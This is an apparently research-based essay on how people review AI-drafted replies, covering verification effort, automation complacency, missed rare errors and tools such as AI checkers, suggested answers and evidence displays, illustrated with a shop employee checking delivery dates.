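The researchers couldn't tell whether people read the drafts they didn't use. They estimated that reading both the patient's message and a draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. If reading the message takes 25 seconds, as it did in San Diego, reading the draft adds 34 seconds. Reading three of the 96 unused drafts would then take more time than using the other four saved. An email program that drafts a reply to every newsletter and receipt could create the same problem, unless people can easily ignore the drafts.

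Other health systems have had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* found that clinicians in a five-week pilot used 20% of the drafts and spent no less time reading or writing, yet reported a lower workload and less emotional exhaustion. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also found that across several pilots, clinicians used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used and often felt less burdened, but didn't consistently save time.

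The clinicians may have felt less burdened because they found editing less tiring than writing, or because they were checking less than they should. Time records can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't separate time spent comparing a dose with the patient's record from time spent rewording the greeting.

### Whether editing takes longer than writing

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated the amount of editing by comparing texts, but didn't measure editing time. No clinician edited the drafts to answer a real patient, because the hospital system didn't allow it.

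The study drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but used 144,000 of them as training data for AI models. It tested the drafts on three much smaller sets, of 300, 300 and 100 messages. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. It counted the content that matched (M), the content the clinician would have to add (A) and the content the clinician would have to delete (D). The score was

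F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

The best commercial model scored 0.26 on the set of 100 partly synthetic messages, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. About 20% of the content of the model's drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the matching parts covered about 43% of the reply. For a ten-sentence reply, the draft would have about 21 sentences, and the clinician would keep four, delete 17 and write six more.

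That makes 23 changes, compared with writing ten sentences from a blank page. The 26% reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and then writing a new reply, but nobody has to delete a draft if the system offers a blank reply.

This count treats deleting a sentence as equal to writing one, which exaggerates the work of editing. On these figures, the draft saves effort if deleting a sentence takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one. Deletion could well be that easy, so the study doesn't establish that editing takes longer than writing. It does suggest that long drafts are slow to review, since the clinician has to read all 17 unwanted sentences before deleting them.

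Many of the changes would also reflect the clinician's preferences rather than errors in the draft. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. But some differences matter. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to change her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

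Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-wrote the study, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. The team plans to measure actual editing time.

### Not knowing when to stop

The verification burden is the time and mental effort people spend working out whether AI output is right. *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article by the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh reprinted by the Kansas Press Association, traces this burden to a conflict David Woods described in 1985, in which an automated system does part of the work but a person remains responsible for the result.

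Feigh, quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), says people usually know when they have finished creating something, but it is less obvious when to stop verifying. A reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. If Tom writes to Mrs Ellison himself, he can stop once he has answered her two questions. If he reviews a draft instead and finds nothing wrong, he can't tell whether the draft is sound or he hasn't looked hard enough.

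Suppose a draft states six facts, one of them wrong, and each takes half a minute to look up. A reviewer with one minute can check two. If they pick the two at random, they have a one in three chance of finding the error. Checking all six takes three minutes and still won't reveal anything the draft left out.

Tom can improve his chances of catching an error if he knows that delivery dates are wrong more often than refund periods. But people may not be good at guessing which statements need checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studied how people verify an AI system's answers with links and web searches. When the answers gave no indication of uncertainty, participants didn't check the wrong ones significantly more often than the right ones.

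Checking has no natural stopping point, so how much people check may depend on how eager they are to finish. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often they did so, or whether they were tired, busy or sure that the output was right.

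When the stakes are higher, people may spend longer on a task without doing it better. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI system's advice, but they weren't more accurate. If Tom's manager fined him for each mistake, he might reread a sentence several times without checking it against the order.

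## How a record of good drafts changes checking

Tom has reviewed 200 drafts from the shop's AI system and has never found a wrong delivery date. Opening the order to check the next draft takes as long as it did for the first, but he has less reason to expect a mistake. If he stops checking, he may be using his time well, or he may have become careless. Checking would drop in either case, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

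### When a check is worth making

A check takes time whether or not the draft is wrong, but it helps only if the draft is wrong and the check catches the error. It therefore pays only if

p × h × L > C

where p is the base rate, h the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, L the cost of an error that reaches the recipient and C the cost of checking.

Suppose Tom takes a minute to check a delivery date against the order, which costs the shop 40p in his time, and he catches nine in ten wrong dates this way. Each wrong date he misses costs the shop £20 in phone calls and a second delivery. If 20% of drafts have the wrong date, each check saves £3.60 on average, far more than it costs. If 2% do, it saves 36p, slightly less than it costs. Checking breaks even when 2.2% of drafts have the wrong date, or a little more if Tom sometimes replaces a correct date with a wrong one.

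The break-even point falls as errors do more harm. A doctor reviewing a reply about a child with signs of ketoacidosis should check it even if dangerous drafts are extremely rare. The break-even point also depends on whose losses are counted. Tom loses a minute by checking, but Mrs Ellison loses a morning if she waits at home on the wrong day, so skipping the check can be sensible for him even when it is a bad choice for her.

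The rule gives a standard for judging complacency. If the base rate is 1%, Tom can skip checking the order system without being complacent. If it is 5% and he still skips it because the last few dates were right, he is checking too little for that rate.

Tom doesn't know the base rate, though, and has to estimate it from his own experience. If he opened all 200 orders and every date was right, he can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 1.5%, and he can reasonably stop checking. If he opened only the first 40, he can only be that confident that it is below about 7%. He learned very little from the other 160 drafts, because he would have sent a wrong date without knowing it unless a customer complained.

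A record of good drafts can mislead even a reviewer who tries to check only as much as necessary. If 2% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer catches a fifth of those errors, they see four in 1,000 drafts instead of 20. As they check less, the AI system appears more accurate, and checking even less seems reasonable.

Experimenters could test whether reviewers check less to use their time sensibly or because they have become complacent. They could make errors more consequential while leaving the drafts unchanged, and only reviewers who were using their time sensibly would then check more. They could also put the correct record beside the draft, so that checking took almost no time and saving time would be a poor explanation for missed errors. Or they could make the drafts worse without warning. Any reviewer might miss the first few errors, but one who wasn't complacent would start checking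 again after finding some.

### Better drafts and weaker review

The share of errors Tom catches across a whole queue depends on how many drafts he checks and how good each check is. If his checks succeed nine times in ten, he catches 60% of wrong dates when he opens the order for two drafts in three, and 20% when he opens it for two in nine.

The residual error rate, the share of messages that still contain an error after review, is

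p(1 − h)

where h is now the catch rate for the whole queue. Review removes the rest, p × h. (This assumes at most one error per draft and no new errors from the reviewer.)

| Per 100 messages | Base rate | Catch rate | Errors removed | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor drafts, frequent checks | 20% | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Somewhat better drafts, few checks | 10% | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Much better drafts, few checks | 2% | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
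| A sudden fault, few checks | 20% | 20% | 4 | 16 |

When the base rate of errors falls from 20% to 2%, the shop sends a fifth as many errors, even though Tom's catch rate has fallen by two-thirds. The shop's email is safer because the drafts are better, and his review now contributes very little. A manager who saw only the fall in complaints might credit the reviewers for it.

A smaller improvement might not help at all. If the developer halves the rate of wrong dates in the AI's drafts, but Tom's catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, he sends as many wrong dates as before.

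If Tom went back to his old checking habits with the much better drafts, he would send 0.8 errors per 100 messages instead of 1.6, but he would have to open about 44 more orders. At the prices above, the extra checking would cost the shop £18 and save it £16, so his lower catch rate is close to the most economical one.

An update to the AI system or a broken link to the order records could bring back the old base rate of errors. If Tom still checks as little as he did last month, he will then send twice as many errors as he did when the drafts were always poor, as the last row shows. How quickly people notice such a change therefore matters more than how much they check while the drafts are good.

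### Steady automation and missed failures

In the best-known experiments on complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than those with the alternating one.

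Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail for 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The steady system detected 14 for half its group and nine for the other half, leaving two or seven for the participant to catch. The varying system switched between the same two detection rates. People with the varying system were catching more than 80% of its misses after the fourth block, while the steady group's catch rate stayed low.

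Saving effort doesn't explain this pattern well. A participant with seven failures to catch has more reason to watch the gauges than one with two, but the two halves of the steady group didn't differ significantly. This surprised the researchers, and it conflicts with the finding, cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, that people catch more failures when a system is less reliable. With about six people in each half, a real difference could have gone undetected.

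A steady record can make people check less than they should given how often the system fails, and they can be slow to recover. Some of the best evidence comes from the last 20 minutes of the experiment, when the researchers switched the automation off without changing anything else, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. Until then, the varying group might sensibly have watched more closely to learn how well the system was working at the moment. With the automation off, both groups clearly had good reason to watch the gauges. The steady group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the varying group.

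The 1992 report explains the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. On this account, consistency matters more than quality. A drafting tool that made a mistake in every tenth email might make Tom complacent as easily as one that erred in every hundredth.

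The idea that people save their attention for other work explains another result better. When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system was steady. Watching the gauges then took no attention away from other work. Tom's case is closer to the harder version, in which participants had other tasks, since he usually has a phone to answer and a queue to clear.

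The simulation also resembles draft review in that people learned little from their failures. A malfunction that a participant missed corrected itself after ten seconds, much as Tom's mistakes disappear from his screen when he presses send. But participants could read a gauge at a glance, whereas checking a date takes a minute in another system. The automation was also far less reliable than a drafting tool that gets 98 dates in 100 right. The researchers suggested in their 1992 report that complacency could also do harm with automation that is 99% reliable, but they didn't test such a system.

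### Missing what seldom appears

Errors are rare in drafts from a source with a good record, and people often miss rare things even when no machine is helping them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

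Wolfe and colleagues later found that rarity mainly made people more reluctant to say yes (a change in criterion), while they could still tell the pictures apart about as well as before (their sensitivity). Some of this reluctance is reasonable, since each extra error caught brings more false alarms when bad drafts are rare. A higher miss rate for rare errors therefore doesn't prove complacency unless the misses do more harm than the extra false alarms would have done.

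Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) suggests that haste is a large part of the problem. When targets were rare, people got used to answering "no" quickly, and they often realised a moment later that they had been wrong. They missed far fewer targets when they could correct their last answer. An email program that lets Tom recall a message for a few seconds gives him a similar chance, but only if he has already seen something that should make him doubt the date, because a wrong date can't be recognised on sight the way a luggage screener recognises a knife.

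Test conditions in medical imaging experiments can differ greatly from ordinary work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, standard reading detected cancer in five women per 1,000. Radiologists may read an image differently after seeing several cancers in a row than after a morning without any.

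### Doctors and a failing aid

Two medical experiments gave participants mostly correct advice at first and worse advice later. In the first, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, people reading mammograms received ten correct suggestions and then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. They were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

It is unclear whether the first ten suggestions made the radiologists less careful, because all of them saw those ten. They might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often if the errors had started with the first image. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged another limitation, which is that they didn't compare the results with readings made without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult in any case, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

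There is better evidence that radiologists put in less effort when an AI system gives them no reason to worry. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on the eye-tracking study, in which breast-screening readers looked less often and for less time at cases where the system had missed a cancer. A draft with no warnings might have the same effect on Tom, though he could read every word of "12 June" and still not doubt the date.

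Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI aid breaks down. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They were told the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the screen also showed a picture from a different recording than the one being played, as a further clue that something was wrong.

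The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they caught 58% of the errors and accepted the other 42%.

Worse advice alone could account for this fall, even if the participants stayed just as careful. Someone who accepted 84% of correct recommendations and rejected 58% of wrong ones throughout would have scored 81% in the first block and 58% in the last. The participants weren't simply deferring at the start either. Agreeing every time would have scored 90% in the first block, so they must have rejected at least one in ten of the correct recommendations.

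Few of them noticed the change. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed. Their average trust in it fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

Half of the participants also classified each recording before they saw the recommendation, a safeguard that didn't improve their results overall. Their unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly, but their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves instead of the system. Tom might do the same if he half remembers that the bookcase was due on 19 June and the draft gives 12 June, because 200 correct dates are a good reason to distrust his memory.

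A doctor who is told that a system is 96% accurate, and who is less accurate alone, has good reason to accept most of its advice, so it would be unfair to call this simply complacency. The participants' mistake was to keep relying on that figure after it stopped being true, and they got no feedback on their answers that could have shown them this. Tom is often in the same position, because he seldom hears how his emails turned out. But he can open the order to check, while the doctors could only replay the recording. His catch rate after a fault could be much higher than theirs if something prompts him to look, and much lower if nothing does.

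### Teachers who distrusted the grader

People can defer to AI without having seen it produce good drafts. The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment saw only one proposed grade, so they couldn't learn whether the supposed AI system was reliable. Yet they left a too-harsh grade 22% further from the fair one when it was labeled as AI-generated.

Saving effort is a poor explanation for that difference, because every teacher had a list showing which answers were correct and could check the grade in a few seconds under either label. The experiment therefore tests automation bias rather than complacency. It resembles reviewing a draft in a system that displays the order next to it, except that grading requires some judgement, unlike checking a delivery date.

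The result is more surprising because the teachers, on average, disapproved of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou said in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). However, these are averages for the whole sample, and the teachers who disliked AI grading may not have been the ones who deferred to it. A teacher can also oppose AI grading because it can't take a child's illness into account, and still expect it to add up correct answers properly.

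The label's effect was about half a point among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some confidence intervals overlap. Still, the pattern gives a manager no reason to assume that the office's most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

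For generous grades, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers finished about 1.9 points from the fair grade when the label named a colleague and 1.8 when it named an AI system, further off than with harsh grades. The estimate of the label's effect is imprecise, though, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41 points) includes the 0.30-point effect found for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the harsh and generous cases, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

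It is less clear why harshness would matter. Goulas and colleagues argue that it made the AI system seem competent, and they attribute more than half of the effect to the teachers' views of the system's ability and responsibility. But they also report that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers deferred to the AI because it seemed more able. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

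If the direction of an error affects how readily people defer to a draft, the same may happen with email. Tom might readily accept a draft that wrongly refuses a refund, because strictness looks like knowledge of the rules, and check more carefully one that wrongly grants it. The grading experiment makes this plausible, but Tom could also accept the refusal for a different reason, because it protects the shop's money.

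### Fact-checkers who overruled a confident AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI output too little weight, whereas the evidence so far might suggest that people generally give it too much. The researchers asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize.

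The AI system's estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements it marked 80% were true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always followed the system. They did better than the system when it was unsure, judging 62% of the statements it marked 50% correctly. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

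The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they declared definitely true and 29% of those they declared definitely false. In a second stage of the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI system's estimates their proper weight would have added only 0.1. By contrast, an earlier study found that professional radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave AI advice too little weight. Tom knows his shop's deliveries better than these participants knew their statements, but he isn't a trained specialist, so it is hard to guess which group he would resemble.

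The participants nevertheless spent about 40% less time on a statement the system marked as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. They seem to have saved effort where they had less to gain from checking. Checking could raise the chance of a correct answer by up to 50 percentage points when the estimate was 50%, worth as much as 17.5 cents, but by at most five points when it was 95%, worth less than two cents. Participants also saw the right answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to rely on the estimates.

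In the second stage, people used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the AI system's estimate, compared with 69% when they didn't. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this reduced effort barely changed the quality of the participants' own judgement overall. However, it lowered their accuracy by about 2.7 points for statements the system was confident were false.

Of all these experiments, this one has the task most like checking the facts in a draft. The participants read a sentence, decided whether to doubt it and could look it up. Mammograms and heart sounds call for a trained eye or ear, and nobody can search the web for the answer. But a fact-checker in a hurry still had to give a verdict, and could fall back on a hunch that might contradict the AI system. If Tom is in a hurry, he sends the AI system's version as it is. So the loss of effort that made the fact-checkers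 rely too little on the AI system could make Tom rely on it too much. Tom also sees no probability beside "12 June", so he can't save his time for the doubtful dates.

Overruling correct output does more harm as AI systems improve. The experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without web access. Agarwal and colleagues later tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on 5,000 of the statements, and it classified 86.4% correctly. If people responded to its estimates as they had responded to GPT-4o's, their answers would be right only 83.0% of the time, so asking them to make the final decision would add more errors than it removed.

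The same thing could happen with email, because a reviewer who changes drafts can spoil good ones. If f is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer makes wrong, the residual error rate becomes

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

If 2% of drafts contain an error and Tom catches 20% of those, his review removes 0.4 errors per 100 messages. If he also introduces an error into one in 200 sound drafts, he adds 0.49 errors per 100 messages, so the shop would send slightly fewer wrong messages without his review.

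## Which aids help reviewers find errors

The shop could give Tom a tool to help him review drafts, but it might improve his results just by making him agree with the AI system more often. If most drafts are sound, he would then spoil fewer good drafts but also catch fewer errors. A test of such a tool therefore has to measure how people did when the AI system was wrong, as well as how they did overall. Several recent studies report both figures, although few of them involved email.

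### A second AI system as a checker

A second AI system could read each draft and flag possible mistakes before Tom sees it. Chen and colleagues designed their checker to do this. On the 100 drafts that a physician also labelled, it found 59 of the 102 specific errors the physician identified (58%). It raised 134 flags, of which 59 (44%) were right.

If each flag took a minute to look into, the reviewer would spend 134 minutes on the 100 drafts, or a little over two minutes per real error. That may be worthwhile for medical advice. The 43 errors without a flag are a bigger concern. A reviewer who would catch a third of errors unaided, roughly as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, would catch about 72% by following up every flag and still reading the rest as carefully as before, provided that the checker and the reviewer don't tend to miss the same errors. A reviewer who read only the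 flagged passages would catch at most 58%. If that reviewer also dismissed three in ten of the correct flags because so many others had been false, the catch rate would be about 40%, not much better than with no checker.

Chen and colleagues didn't show the flags to reviewers, so we don't know which of these outcomes is most likely. In the breast-screening study, readers using the AI system found far fewer of the cancers it failed to mark than they did when working alone, so reviewers may also miss more of the errors that aren't flagged. A larger share of the flags would also be false in an office where errors are rarer.

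Less specific flags were more often correct. When the checker only had to name the broad kind of problem, such as clinical reasoning, it found 64% of the problems, and about 60% of its flags were correct. But a reviewer told only that the reasoning may be faulty has more text to search. Giving the checker examples of clinicians' earlier replies made a larger difference. Without them, it found 29% of the specific errors, and 23% of its flags were correct. A shop could probably improve its own checker by supplying replies its staff have written.

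Some evidence from programming suggests that people do better with an AI checker. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of CriticGPT, an AI model that points out bugs in computer code. Its criticism improved people's performance, but people working with the model did no better than the model alone.

### Suggested answers with reasons

Shi and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 416 people made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions. Each question asked whether a message from an AI system was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user would prefer. One set of raters worked without help. Another saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with a short reason for each. A third used Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into parts and filled in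 the answers it was confident about. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions Sonnet got right alone | about 76% | about 84% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong alone | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions split up by Gemini, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
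| Questions Gemini got right alone | about 78% | about 89% |
| Questions Gemini got wrong alone | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed raters' overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In every 100 questions, raters gained about five correct answers where Sonnet was right and lost between five and six where it was wrong.

The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% shows that, with help, people corrected fewer of the mistakes the model tends to make. It doesn't measure how often they caught bad advice, because it covers questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, and the suggestions raters saw came from a separate run. Those suggestions could include the right answer even if Sonnet alone had missed it. On some factual questions, Sonnet alone could also search the web, while the version that wrote the suggestions couldn't.

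Shi and colleagues do not report assigning people to conditions at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the fall. On the robot questions, for example, only 11 people worked without help. But the fall was large and appeared with both kinds of help, so these differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

Offering alternatives didn't protect people from a wrong answer. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on deception questions and 16% on preferred-reply questions, both worse than chance. The screen didn't show which answer Sonnet ranked first, so the raters weren't deferring to a ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answers may have persuaded them, or they may have been prone to the same mistakes as Sonnet.

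In one case, raters compared two replies to a person who had asked about harmful effects of music. Both made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether these resembled what the person had seen in a movie. The person had preferred the reply with the question, as did all three raters who worked without help. Sonnet wrote a note objecting that the question seemed out of place, and all three raters who saw the note chose the other reply. Neither Sonnet nor the raters had seen the earlier conversation. Similarly, an AI adviser that hasn't read Mrs Ellison's previous letters could persuade Tom to cut the one sentence that suits her.

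Suggestions did less damage in an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. They showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The questions were very hard, so people had fewer correct answers to change to wrong ones.

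The closest everyday equivalent is an email program that offers Tom three versions of a reply. If all three give the date as 12 June, he may take their agreement as confirmation, although all three could be wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

People seem to judge accuracy better when an AI system gives them evidence and leaves the verdict to them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, a task close to fact-checking a draft. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this material.

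Jain and colleagues focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. When its verdict was right, people without help were correct 71.3% of the time, and people who saw only its search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 61.5% and 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were correct about 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

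Search results without the selected quotations made no detectable difference, so selecting the relevant passage for reviewers seems to matter. The assistant can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation. In Tom's office, the equivalent would be to show the delivery date from the order system next to the draft, without a green tick marking the draft as correct.

Looking things up helped less in an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants read an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and could then research it online. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half also received questions that GPT-4 wrote to guide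 their research, but these gave them no overall advantage.

All the participants could go online, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have done better without research. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Jain's raters also read an AI system's claim before seeing any evidence, so confirmation bias can't fully explain why the results differ. The freelancers probably had more trouble interpreting what they found, since a layperson can easily misread a web page about surgery.

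Tom is unlikely to misread the delivery date when he checks it, because the order gives only one date and it isn't 12 June. He could more easily misread the returns policy. If he searches it for "30 days", he will find the phrase, feel reassured and may stop before the condition about assembled furniture. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people who worked with an AI coding agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They missed these defects because they made only generic checks or misread the evidence. A prompt to read the whole returns policy would probably help Tom more than a prompt to check the draft.

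A reviewer could also ask for the case against the draft. In the longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias*, people who read arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall. In the study by Jain and colleagues, two opposing arguments did not help raters when the assistant was right or harm them when it was wrong, and the raters may have ignored the arguments.

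The benefit of evidence may also fade with experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy. A new employee may therefore gain more from a tool than an experienced employee would. But Tom can't learn from practice when Mrs Ellison's bookcase is due, so the order record should stay useful.

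### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Making reviewers answer first is another way to keep the AI system from influencing them. Tom might have to note the delivery date and refund terms before the draft appears. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong advice after making an initial decision. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people also followed faulty advice less often if they had already answered.

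The heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues found no such benefit. When every recommendation was wrong, 52.1% of final answers were correct among doctors who judged first, compared with 64.6% among those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −2 to 27 points, so the result doesn't establish that judging first did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely in that setting. The doctors who judged first gave initial answers that were as accurate as before, so they must have changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

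*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also found that making a judgement before seeing AI feedback does not fully protect people from its errors. Participants interpreted X-ray images, then saw an AI system's feedback and could change their answers. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students.

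In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested two less demanding versions. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's answer. They asked for it in about 27% of cases and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it. In another, participants made their own judgement first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed. They followed this advice less than advice they saw from the start, which may be partly because they saw the delayed advice only when they already disagreed with it.

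The mixed results may depend on how confident people are in their first judgement. The doctors in the heart-sound trial had only their own interpretation of each recording to weigh against a system that was supposedly 96% accurate. If Tom notes the delivery date from memory, he may give it up just as easily. Copying it from the order would give him a good reason to keep it, but then he does all the research himself and the draft saves him only the writing.

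### Drafting in smaller pieces

The phone email experiment in *Content-Driven Local Response* gives little support to the idea that single sentences are easier to check than a whole message, or that approving each one might make reviewers think about it. Its 126 participants each answered nine emails, three with sentence suggestions, three with whole-message drafts and three without AI. Before each email, they read a briefing with information the reply had to reflect, such as a date when they weren't available. The AI didn't receive the briefing.

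| | Sentence suggestions | Whole-message drafts | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted text left unedited | 92.3% of suggestions | 77.8% of emails | – |
| Emails that missed a key point | 23% | 18% | 13% |
| Average time per email | 2.95 min | 2.03 min | 3.20 min |

The first row is less informative than the second because it compares sentences with whole messages, and a sentence offers fewer reasons to edit. In the second row, people who could build a reply from suggested sentences missed key points more often than people with whole drafts, and took almost a minute longer. The paper suggests that when suggestions appear automatically, people may settle for text that is merely good enough.

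However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of suggesting text in small pieces, because the version with sentence suggestions also had a button that rewrote or generated the whole message. For about 136 of the 378 emails in that version, people went more or less straight to the button. Participants also had no real recipient and were paid the same however well they replied, so they may have been less careful than at work.

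Whether people gave the AI system any input before it wrote mattered more. In 83 emails across both AI versions, the system generated a full reply without any input from the participant, and 49% of these emails missed a key point. The system could include the point only by a lucky guess, so participants added it themselves in at most about half of the cases. Once the analysis accounted for emails like these, emails that began as whole-message drafts were about as likely as unaided ones to include the key point. People who gave no input may also have been less careful in other ways. Still, if Tom types "arrives 19 June, no returns once assembled" before the system drafts anything, he only has to check that the system used these facts correctly, instead of having to notice that they are wrong or missing.

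Dividing a check into parts has had mixed results. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into parts and ask people about the parts where it was unsure. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that needed a web search and by 25 on questions about long texts, though there were at most a few dozen questions of each kind. On three sets of questions about deception, accuracy was zero. Xu and colleagues think the parts covered what a conversation was about but left out whether the speaker was being deceptive. A list of facts to verify in Tom's draft could miss problems with tone in the same way. He could check the date, the address and the refund period without considering how the message would sound to someone who had already complained.

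### Warnings and highlighted passages

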